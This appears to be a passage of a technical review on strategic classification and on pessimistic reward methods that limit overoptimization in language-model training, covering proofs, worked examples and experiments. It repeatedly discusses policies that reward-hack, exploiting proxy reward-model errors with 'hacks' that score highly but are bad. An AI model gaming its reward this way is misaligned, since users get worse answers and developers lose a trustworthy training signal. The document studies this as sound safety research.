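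Miller and colleagues add that these are "not hardness results per se". An employer can run a trial, and may already know that a training course works. The theorem also concerns a method that gives the right answer in every case, so an employer with one particular rule could still guess correctly by luck. But plausible guesses are sometimes wrong. The paper cites evidence that employers who reward punctuality don't get the higher productivity one might expect.

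A rule that uses only a symptom of quality can reward improvement, provided that the easiest way to change the symptom includes changing the cause. Dropping every feature that doesn't cause quality can therefore remove an incentive to improve. In their counterexample, job performance Y depends on a skill X, and a test result Z depends on Y. Raising Z alone does nothing for Y. But if working on X and Z together is easier than working on Z alone, people who want a higher Z will also raise X, and their performance will improve.

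The same reduction also applies to the earlier theorem on strict cut-offs, which assumed that a change costs more the more it raises the likelihood of a good outcome. Read causally, this likelihood is the one after the person has made the change. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such costs from data also requires knowing the causes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) takes the diagram of causes as given, describes the classifiers that would induce the desired effort, and shows that finding one can still be computationally difficult.

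### When every move is genuine

The designer's problem is much easier if gaming is impossible. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, in which a somewhat stricter rule can make fewer mistakes.

Consider a hiring test on which people who score at least θ will do the job well. The employer doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from examples. Applicants can raise their real skill by up to r if that gets them hired. If the employer's cut-off lies anywhere from θ to θ + r, it makes no errors. Everyone it hires is qualified, because the cut-off is at least θ, and every qualified person can reach the cut-off. Suppose that θ is 0.6, r is 0.1 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

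| Cut-off | Errors if nobody moves | Errors if moves are gaming | Errors if moves are genuine | Applicants who become qualified, if moves are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

A cut-off that is 0.05 too high does no harm to accuracy, but one that is 0.01 too low leads a tenth of all applicants to improve only to 0.59, which leaves them unqualified. An employer unsure of θ should therefore aim high. Attias and colleagues' method does this by setting the cut-off at the lowest score of any qualified person in the training examples. With 30 random examples, this cut-off has about a 96% chance of being within 0.1 above θ. In ordinary learning, where nobody changes their score, more examples reduce the error, but no finite number can be relied on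 to make it zero.

The last column shows a loss that the error rate leaves out. At a cut-off of 0.60, a tenth of applicants improve and become qualified. At 0.70 the employer still makes no errors, but nobody becomes qualified. People between 0.5 and 0.6 can't reach 0.70, so they stay as they are and the employer correctly refuses them. Only people between 0.6 and 0.7 make an effort, and they were already qualified. Attias and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts neither the effort of qualified people nor the lost chances of unqualified ones as errors. So even where gaming is impossible, a conservative cut-off can block improvement, and a designer who looks only at accuracy won't notice. Attias and colleagues also study a variant where applicants are points in a network and can move to neighbouring points. There, they show that a learner can also ensure people who could improve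 get the chance.

With several features, the zero-error argument depends on which family of rules the employer chooses from. Attias and colleagues' learner accepts the smallest region that contains all the qualified examples. This is safe if the family is *intersection-closed*, meaning that for any two rules in the family, some rule in it accepts exactly the applicants that both accept. Rules of the form "each feature must lie within a certain range" have this property. In such a family, the smallest region lies inside the true one, so nobody can move into a place that is wrongly marked as good. Attias and colleagues prove that these families are learnable however people are able to move, as long as the family's flexibility is limited (its VC dimension is finite).

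Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, found the exact condition a family of rules must meet for a learner restricted to it to succeed. For any set of training examples that includes at least one unqualified person, the rules in the family that fit the examples must include a single strictest one, whose accepted region lies inside that of every other rule that fits. If this holds and the family's flexibility is limited, the learner can succeed for every population and every pattern of possible moves. If it doesn't hold, the learner must fail for some populations and moves.

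Attias and colleagues give an example where caution doesn't work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and everyone in the middle half is qualified except people at a single score b, which no finite set of examples reveals. People in the middle half can't move, while people in the outer half can move to any score. If a rule accepts b, the whole outer half may move there and be wrongly accepted. If it accepts so few scores that it probably excludes b, it rejects a large part of the qualified middle. Either way, the expected error is at least 25%, however much data the learner has. The example harshly assumes that everyone who could move to a bad score does so, but it shows that a learner can't be cautious when it can't tell which direction is safe.

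Genuine change can also make an applicant less qualified. Attias and colleagues give the example of an athletics selector who wants endurance but measures strength. A good marathon runner whom the selector rejects might train for strength and lose endurance, becoming unqualified in order to be accepted. Because of cases like this, learning a classifier can be harder when people really change than when they only pretend to.

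All this assumes that the training labels are correct. As Sharma and Sun note, a weak student who happened to revise the right pages may pass, and then the lowest passing score is no longer a safe cut-off. For rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, they construct a method that tolerates limited noise of this kind and, for certain well-behaved populations, reaches the lowest error possible under that noise.

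Attias and colleagues also ran experiments on three real datasets and an artificial one. Models trained to avoid false acceptances made more errors at first than ordinary models, but their errors fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as refused applicants improved. The researchers simulated the improvement, so the experiments confirm that the mechanism works on realistic data but don't test whether real applicants would improve.

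### When applicants can do either

Most applicants can both pad their applications and improve. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes the rule a designer would want in that case. It accepts people who are already qualified, rejects those who can't become qualified, and leads everyone who can improve to do so. Such a rule may not exist for a given population. More recent papers model whether making a rule stricter at least pushes people toward improving.

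Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, let each applicant choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Improving costs more but tends to raise the score further, and it makes the person qualified. The size of the gain is partly luck. Which responses occur depends on the cost of improving:

| Cost of improving | What people do, from far below the cut-off up to just below it |
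|---|---|
| Low | nothing, improve, game |
| Moderate | nothing, game, improve, game |
| High | nothing, game |

People just below the cut-off choose gaming in every case, since a small trick will probably be enough to pass. Raising or lowering the cut-off moves these bands up or down the score scale without changing their order. If improving takes so much effort that nobody chooses it, no cut-off will lead anyone to improve, however strict it is.

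A stricter cut-off can lead applicants to improve when improving enough to pass is within reach. As an invented example, suppose padding adds up to 5 points and a course adds up to 15. An unqualified applicant at 57 facing a cut-off of 60 will pad. If the cut-off rises to 65, padding isn't enough, and the applicant takes the course. At 75 the course isn't enough either, and the applicant gives up. A qualified applicant at 62, who needed to do nothing when the cut-off was 60, has to pad when it is 65.

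Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a version of this by comparing a firm that takes people's responses into account with one that ignores them. The first firm sets a higher cut-off, so fewer unqualified people get in by gaming, but more qualified people have to game to get in. If improving is not too burdensome, more people of both kinds get in by improving. The result holds only under narrow conditions. It requires symmetric, bounded score distributions that overlap by a suitable amount, gaming that works equally well for qualified and unqualified people, and several inequalities linking the size of the gains to the spread of the scores. In effect, these conditions put the higher cut-off where many people will find a course worthwhile rather than give up.

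The same reasoning applies when a firm lowers its cut-off for a disadvantaged group to equalize acceptance rates. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that, under similar conditions, unqualified members of that group game more and fewer of the group's members get in by improving.

### Repeated screening

Gaming has to be repeated for each decision, a weakness that can be exploited only over a series of decisions. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who faces a series of tests. Passing brings promotion to a better-paid level, failing brings relegation, and an uncertain result leaves the person where they are. A unit of genuine effort raises the test result as much as a unit of gaming but costs more (c⁺ rather than c⁻), so everyone games when there is only one test.

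When tests are repeated, a fraction γ of a person's skill survives to the next round. Let β be the value the person places now on a unit of reward in the next round. A unit of skill gained today saves γ units of effort next time, which is worth βγc⁺ today, so its net cost is (1 − βγ)c⁺. Huang and colleagues prove that if this net cost is more than c⁻, the cost of gaming, nobody improves, whatever the tests are. If it is less, improvement becomes possible. When β and γ are both 0.9, improvement is possible as long as genuine effort costs less than about five times as much as gaming.

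Whether people improve then depends on how high the bar is. Huang and colleagues worked out the best long-term behaviour for two levels separated by one test. They assume that being in the upper level helps people keep up their skill, as when a good exam result gets a student more of the teacher's attention.

| Height of the bar | Best behaviour for someone below it |
|---|---|
| Very low | game at least part of the way |
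| Low | improve if the bar is within reach, otherwise do nothing |
| Higher | improve if close, game if further away, do nothing if very far |
| Very high | game if the bar is within reach, otherwise do nothing |

At a very low bar, the help that comes with the upper level more than maintains the required skill, so the person can game now and rely on that help later. This result also requires a large enough reward and gaming that isn't too easy. At a very high bar, so much skill fades each round that maintaining it isn't worth the effort. Raising the bar shifts effort from gaming to improvement only between these extremes, and past that range it shifts effort back to gaming.

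Huang and colleagues disagree with Alhanouti and Naghizadeh about who games. In the repeated model, when the bar is fairly high, people close to it improve and people further away game. In the single-decision model, the people closest to the bar always game. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether people will be tested again. Closing a small gap permanently is worthwhile if they will be, but gaming is an easy way to cover a small gap for a single decision. A designer would need to know which situation applied before predicting whom a stricter rule would push towards improvement.

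A designer can also replace one high bar with many small steps. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable series of thresholds can bring a person to any level by honest effort alone. The help that comes with each level matters here. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) found a ceiling on skill in a related model without this help (*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*), because people with more skill lose more of it each round.

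That second model compares someone who never games with someone who never improves, where each chooses the action with the highest return in the current round. If the steps are small enough, the person who never games does better in the long run. The guarantee fails when gaming has a much lower cost than improving or the reward is very large. The main simulations were not a demanding check, because the two costs were close, at 0.75 per unit for gaming and 0.80 for improving. The tests in this model also give no decision when the result is uncertain, so the applicant keeps their place and can try again, which is a milder kind of caution than refusing them.

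### What a rule needs in order to tell the two apart

In all the models where applicants have a choice, a rule favours improvement only because improving differs from gaming in some way that matters to the applicant. Studying raises two marks at once, skill lasts into the next round, and a course adds more points than padding. If gaming and improving were equally hard, raised the score equally and lasted equally long, applicants would have no reason to prefer either, and a stricter cut-off wouldn't give them one. The designer also has to know which changes cause better outcomes, and can't learn this from scores alone. In the lending example, the lender has to make the loans and wait to find out whether the repayment rate is 60% or 70%.

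## Proofs about which improvements pessimistic rewards keep

A lender that raises its cut-off by five points makes applicants near the line climb further. A developer who subtracts five points from every reward changes nothing. In best-of-n sampling, the answer with the highest score still has the highest score. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy gives an answer y with probability

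π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting 5 from every reward multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z by e^(−5/β), and the factor cancels. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each prompt.

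A conservative reward therefore affects training only by penalizing some answers more than others, unless the developer uses it as a classifier and keeps only answers above a fixed score. In that case, lowering every score excludes more answers.

Raising its score is also no burden to a language model, so training has no counterpart to the effort made by qualified applicants who get in. Qualified applicants rejected under a stricter rule correspond to good answers that the reward scores too low. Users bear that loss, and they can't know that they could have had a better answer.

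### Why answers with few ratings win

Training against a fixed reward model resembles *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a learner must learn from past records without trying anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace much of the difficulty to options with few records. A learner that picks the option with the highest average past rating will often pick one whose ratings were high by luck, and luck affects the average most when an option has few ratings.

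Suppose a familiar answer has 100 ratings and a true reward of 1. Another 100 answers have one rating each. Of these, 99 are worthless (true reward 0) and one is excellent (true reward 2). Each rating equals the true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating among the 99 worthless answers will typically be about 2.5. A pessimistic rule subtracts 3/√N from each answer's average rating, where N is the number of ratings that answer has, so the familiar answer loses 0.3 and each of the others loses 3.

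| Rule | Picks the familiar answer | Picks the excellent answer | Picks a worthless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 32% | 68% | 0.65 |
| Highest average minus 3/√N | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1.03 |

Pessimism raises average quality by more than half. It also cuts the excellent answer's chances from about one in three to one in twenty.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee is easy to prove for a single choice like this one. We assume that no estimate is off by more than its penalty, and compare the chosen answer with any other answer a.

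1. The chosen answer's true reward is at least its penalized score, because the penalty is at least as large as the error.
2. That score is at least as high as a's penalized score, or the rule would have chosen a.
3. The penalized score of a is at least a's true reward minus twice its penalty, once for the possible error and once for the deduction.

So the chosen answer is worse than a by at most twice a's penalty. This bound no longer depends on how uncertain the learner is about the other answers. In the example, comparison with the familiar answer guarantees a true reward of at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while comparison with the excellent answer guarantees only 2 − 6 = −4.

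For tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along the path the best policy would take. They call this an oracle property, since the learner does about as well as if the relevant records had been identified in advance. The guarantee depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the best policy, and not on which behavior is most common in the data. If a past policy usually gave mediocre answers but the data include enough records of its excellent ones, the pessimistic learner can do better than that policy.

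Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better than the pessimistic one in the worst case. For any method, there is a problem of this kind and a dataset for which the expected shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. The pessimistic method matches this limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. This is a strong argument for pessimism when a developer knows nothing about unfamiliar answers, but a weaker one when the developer has reason to think that most of them are good, because a worst-case result doesn't depend on how common each case is.

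The size of the deduction depends on how one measures uncertainty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two kinds of penalty. One uses only the number of records, so it has to allow for the largest possible variation in outcomes. The other also uses how much the outcomes actually varied, so it deducts less from options with steady outcomes. This gives a good answer with few but consistent ratings a better chance of being chosen, but it does the same for a hack that fools every rater. The proofs don't cover such hacks because they assume that ratings are right on average.

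### Coverage in best-of-n sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar result for choosing among a language model's own answers. They write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on answers from the starting model. For a better policy π*, they measure coverage by the coefficient

C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π* gives

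A high C means poor coverage. If π* always gives the same answer and the starting model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100.

A reward model with a small average error can still be far off on a rare answer. If ε is 0.05, the model could be off by 0.5 on an answer that appears 1% of the time and exactly right on everything else, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². In general, the error on a rare answer can be as large as ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of π* by at least a quarter of this amount in some case, however many answers it samples. For an improvement that the starting model produces once in a million tries, ε√C is 50, so a guarantee of that size is uninformative if true rewards run from 0 to 1.

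Ordinary best-of-n doesn't always reach even this limit. The bound on its shortfall has one part that shrinks in proportion to C/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows in proportion to ε√n, because a larger sample also contains more overrated answers. Even at the best n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001 when ε is 0.001. If the developer chooses n well, best-of-n nearly matches the limit when no answer is much more likely under π* than under the starting model.

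Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the probability

π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the *χ² divergence*, another measure of distance from the starting policy. It penalizes a large increase in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall matches the limit up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples never pushes the result below the guaranteed level. But the right β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

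Suppose the starting model gives a familiar answer 98% of the time, a good new answer 1% of the time and a hack 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1, 3 and 3. With β set to 1, the methods give:

| Method | Familiar answer | Good new answer | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Best of 100 | 13.3% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| KL penalty | 86.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| χ² penalty | 94.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

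The χ² penalty lets each unfamiliar answer triple its share, while best-of-100 multiplies it by more than forty. The penalty can't favour the good answer over the hack, because the formula uses only the score and the starting probability. Coverage describes how often the starting model gives an answer, and a bad answer can be as rare as a good one.

A similar guarantee exists for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each. They apply a correction for each prompt, then base each answer's final probability on the lowest that any of the policies gives it. They prove that, when the sets of prompts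 and answers are finite, the resulting policy competes with any single policy that the data cover well. Plain DPO can do much worse than such a policy unless the data also cover every other policy it might have produced.

Training on separate subsets makes the policies' random errors more independent than those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, but it doesn't remove a mistake that annotators make throughout the dataset.

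To motivate pessimism, Barla and colleagues describe two answers, one with a slightly higher estimated reward and much greater uncertainty. They call the other answer the more reasonable choice, which is right if the aim is to avoid a bad outcome. But if the estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, the uncertain answer is better on average. The case for the cautious choice gets stronger when training has searched through many answers for a high score, because the highest-scoring answer is then more likely to be overrated.

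### Deriving the usual rules from one expression

The deduction in the coverage proofs is calculated from the data, while developers who use an ensemble base theirs on the spread of its scores. Hahami and colleagues obtain the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from an expression that comes from a short calculation.

Let p be the distribution of rewards that an answer might have. The imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution q, at a penalty of β times the KL divergence of q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

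minimum over q of: E_q[r] + β KL(q, p)

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling. This gives q(r) = p(r)e^(−r/β)/M, where M is the average of e^(−r/β) under p. For this q, log(q/p) equals −r/β − log M, so the KL term contributes −E_q[r] − β log M. The two E_q[r] terms cancel, leaving

effective reward = −β log M

Expanding this in powers of 1/β gives

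mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The first two terms are the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, only the mean remains. When β is close to zero, M is approximately the lowest score.

The term after the variance matters for surprising answers because it is positive when the spread comes from an unusually high score and negative when it comes from an unusually low one. In the earlier example with five scorers, the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gave a reward of 1 to both Answer B (4, 4, 4, 4, −1) and Answer C (2, 2, 2, 2, 7). With the matching β of 1, the full expression gives B a reward of 0.58 and C a reward of 2.22. C then beats Answer A, which every scorer rated 2, while B still loses to A. So C ranked below A because of the approximation, not because of pessimism itself. Under the full expression, a higher score from one scorer can never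 lower an answer's reward.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the higher terms. When β is small, a single low score can also change the value of the full expression a lot.

The same algebra has an optimistic version. Treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is ideal, and averaging it over the uncertainty, gives an effective reward of +β log E[e^(r/β)], which is higher for uncertain answers. Uncertainty therefore justifies lowering a reward only when combined with an adversary, which represents the expectation that training will exploit the reward model's errors.

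### Three scorers and four answers

Suppose three reward models score four answers as follows.

| Answer | Scores | True reward | Mean | Variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good novel answer | 3.2, 2.0, 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Hack | 3.2, 2.0, 0.8 | −1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Shared hack | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Any rule that uses only the scores must give the good novel answer and the hack the same reward, because their scores are the same. The mean ranks both above the familiar answer, and the minimum ranks both below it. The variance penalty ranks both below it when 2 − 0.96λ is less than 1, which happens once λ passes about 1.04. Hahami and colleagues, like many statisticians, estimate variance by dividing by one less than the number of scores, which raises the variance to 1.44 and lowers the threshold to about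 0.69. The full expression penalizes the two answers less, and ranks them below the familiar one only when β is less than about 0.18, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.7.

Which ranking is better depends on the share s of outputs with this pattern of scores that are good. Their average true reward is 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1, which exceeds the familiar answer's reward of 1 when s is more than two-thirds.

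| Share of such outputs that are good | Average true reward if allowed | Average if replaced by the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1 |

If 50% of the outputs on which the scorers disagree are genuine improvements, a penalty strong enough to block these outputs doubles average quality, although half of what it blocks was better than the replacement. If 80% are, the same penalty does more harm than good. A developer can't tell the percentage from the scores but could estimate it by having people check a sample of these outputs. A fourth scorer would help only if it rated the good answer and the hack differently.

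Hahami and colleagues point out that standard preference training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which discards information about how sure people were. They recommend training methods that keep this information. The spread of scores from these better-calibrated reward models would be a better guide to how doubtful an answer is, but a pessimistic reward could still penalize a doubtful answer that is good.

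All of these rules give the shared hack a score of 2.5, and pessimism can make it more common. Suppose the starting model gives all four answers equally often, and training uses a KL penalty with β set to 1. With plain averaging, the trained model gives the shared hack 41% of the time and the good novel answer 25% of the time. With a variance penalty of λ = 1.5, the shared hack rises to 66% and the good novel answer falls to 10%. Average true reward falls from −0.07 to −0.42 because the penalty lowers the scores of answers that compete with the shared hack.

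### Guarding against regret instead of low value

A method can also become less pessimistic by changing what it protects against. A *value-robust* method picks the policy with the highest reward in its worst plausible case. A *regret-robust* method measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy in each plausible case, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two. In its main setting, each prompt has a finite number of possible answers, and the proxy rewards for those answers are off by at most δ in total.

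Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. A policy's value is lowest when the answer it gives most often is worth 2 points less than its score, so the value-robust policy splits evenly between the top two answers. For regret, another bad case is that an answer the policy seldom gives is worth 2 points more than its score. The regret-robust policy therefore gives the top answer 75% of the time and the next one 25%.

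| True rewards of the three answers | Value-robust policy | Regret-robust policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 (the proxy is right) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 5, 2, 0 (it underrates the top answer) | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 0 (it overrates the top answer) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |

The optimal regret-robust policy follows what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling rule. Every answer except the top one gets a probability proportional to how far its proxy reward rises above a threshold, and the top answer gets the rest. A larger δ lowers the threshold, so more answers get some probability. The policy always gives the top-scoring answer when δ is very small, and approaches choosing uniformly among all answers when δ is very large.

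Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward always rises with the proxy reward, the regret-robust policy achieves at least as much true reward as the value-robust one. They show that, for any k, the regret-robust policy assigns at least as much total probability to the k answers with the highest proxy reward. Since those answers also have the highest true reward, shifting probability toward them cannot lower the true reward the policy achieves.

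The theorem assumes that the proxy ranks the answers correctly, which would make both precautions unnecessary. A developer with such a proxy should always choose the top-scoring answer, which earns 3 in the first row of the table. More search could never lead to a worse answer, so overoptimization couldn't occur. The theorem therefore compares what the two methods give up when there is nothing to guard against. If the proxy ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order, the same proof would favour the value-robust policy. Much smaller errors can also make that policy the better one, as in the last row of the table, where the proxy overrates only the top answer.

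In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the proxy and the held-out reward model agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The theorem's assumption didn't hold there, so the regret-robust method's higher score is only experimental evidence. An average over pairs also gives little information about the high-scoring, unfamiliar answers that training pushes the model toward, where a wrong ranking matters most.

Wang and colleagues also compare how the two methods' guarantees depend on data coverage. The value-robust method's possible shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the regret-robust method's depends on how that policy differs from each rival that could plausibly be best. If the policies mostly give the same answers, the shared answers cancel out and the regret-robust guarantee can be much tighter. But one plausible rival that relies on answers the data barely cover can make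 the regret-robust guarantee looser than the value-robust one, even when the data cover the best policy well.

In training, the regret-robust method adds a bonus to high-scoring answers that the current policy seldom gives, which is the opposite of penalizing unfamiliar answers. The bonus gives a rare improvement a better chance of being kept, but a rare hack with the same score and probability gets the same bonus.

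### One deduction for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reduce pessimism by considering a policy's answers together. In its last step, a reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Their method, AdvPO, treats the features as sound and the weights as uncertain. It looks for the plausible weights that would be worst for the policy as a whole and trains the policy against those weights.

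Suppose a reward model might favour long answers too much or too little, overrating one kind of answer by up to 1 point and underrating the other by the same amount. A policy gives long and short answers equally often. A penalty on each output deducts a point from every answer because each might be overrated, even though the same mistake can't overrate both kinds. AdvPO must use one set of weights for all answers, so the errors cancel and it deducts nothing.

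The general proof uses the triangle inequality. If each answer's uncertain features are represented as a vector, the average vector can't be longer than the average length of the vectors. AdvPO's deduction grows with the length of the average vector, while the per-output deduction grows with the average length, so AdvPO's is never larger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AdvPO uses uncertainty less conservatively.

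The proof shows that AdvPO gives a higher guaranteed minimum for the true reward of the same policy. It doesn't show that training with AdvPO produces a better policy, or that the smaller deduction helps good outputs more than bad ones. The advantage comes from variety among the outputs. If the policy in the example gave only long answers, both methods would deduct a full point. Training that settles on one new style of answer tends towards this situation, whether the style is an improvement or a hack.

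Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that AdvPO is less pessimistic than Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, although they present the result as a comparison with earlier ensemble-based penalties. The per-output penalty in the proof uses the same features and weights as AdvPO, rather than the variance of several reward models' scores. The uncertainty estimate behind the proof also assumes an infinitely wide neural network, a common simplification in theory.

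AdvPO also guards against excessive caution by scoring the policy's answers relative to reference answers, such as ones that annotators preferred, so uncertainty about features that both share cancels out. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds a pull towards the references, which helps if the references are good on average. An improvement benefits from this pull only if it resembles a reference.

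The guarantee also requires a range of plausible weights wide enough to include the true ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a very wide range makes training too pessimistic, while a narrow one may exclude the true weights and send training in the wrong direction. They found the right width hard to determine in advance, so they tried four settings and chose the one that gave the highest reward on validation prompts while keeping uncertainty stable late in training.

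## Training experiments judged by a stronger reward model

How much a conservative reward helps depends on how many of the outputs it penalizes are good, which the proofs don't establish. Training experiments measure the overall effect. Most follow Gao and colleagues' design, in which a language model trains against proxy reward models and a held-out gold model scores the results. Some runs use the proxies' plain scores and others use pessimistic ones. Because the gold model never supplies a training reward, exploiting the proxy doesn't raise a policy's gold score unless the gold model has the same weakness.

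### Early success with ensembles

Coste and colleagues were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their main proxies had 44 million, and their gold model, an existing reward model trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members. They ran the experiments both with the gold model's labels intact and with 25% of them reversed, because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more.

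The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. At 12,500, the answers the ensembles chose had gold scores up to about 30% higher than those a single reward model chose when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy.

Those figures cover the plain mean as well as the two conservative rules, so they don't isolate the effect of pessimism. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe within the number of samples they could generate. Pessimism therefore had little to prevent, and most of the 30% gain probably came from averaging, which ranks answers more accurately than one model does. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean led to overoptimization, but optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted reward did not.

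Coste and colleagues also counted how often each method's answer got a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer to the same prompt. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. With noisy labels, the results were:

| Search method and size of the reward models | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
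| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Deducting reward for disagreement within the ensemble added 0.4 to 3.6 points over averaging alone in best-of-n sampling, and about 7 or 8 points in PPO. The gain was probably larger in PPO because best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model gives, whereas PPO can move the policy towards answers that model would almost never give. PPO therefore has more room to exploit one mistaken member of the ensemble.

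The variance of the five scores fits this explanation. Over a PPO run with noisy labels, it grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted reward. So the policy trained on the mean did drift towards outputs on which the reward models disagreed, and the deduction mostly prevented this. The variance doesn't measure how many of those outputs were good.

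In PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A KL penalty on its own had to be 20 times larger to do the same, and it lowered performance a lot. Because the combined approach relied mainly on disagreement, this suggests that penalizing disagreement prevents overoptimization with less harm to genuine improvement than penalizing distance from the starting policy.

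### How well disagreement tracks error

A penalty can target the reward model's errors better than the KL penalty does and still target them poorly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. When they used the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label next, the reward models learned no faster than with randomly chosen comparisons. They blamed this partly on the similarity of the ensemble's members, which all started from the same language model.

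Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found a similar weakness. They trained five reward models on general preference data and tested them on ordinary chat, mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The models disagreed about the same amount on all of these, although most were far from the training data. A deduction based on this disagreement would therefore have been little larger for unfamiliar material.

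One remedy is to train the ensemble members to differ. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from a single base model and gave each member its own small set of add-on matrices, a common way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original parameters. They added a term to the training objective that pushes these matrices apart. Without the term, uncertainty rose so quickly early in policy training that it hardly distinguished the outputs with the best gold scores from the overoptimized outputs that came later, so a penalty based on it would have lowered the rewards of both by similar amounts. With the term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training. This is more useful, but a measure that rises steadily as the policy moves away from its starting point may again be partly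 measuring that distance.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. When the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score, it overoptimized. When they deducted the ensemble's uncertainty from that score, the overoptimization disappeared and the gold score improved, but the proxy score fell. They suggested that the deduction may keep the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality". They also warned that the deduction might be too conservative about good outputs that differ only slightly from the training data.

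This was a conjecture, since Zhai and colleagues did not check which outputs the policy had stopped producing. The lower proxy score isn't evidence for it, because a policy that maximizes the score minus a deduction normally scores lower than one that maximizes the score alone, even if every output it gives up is a hack.

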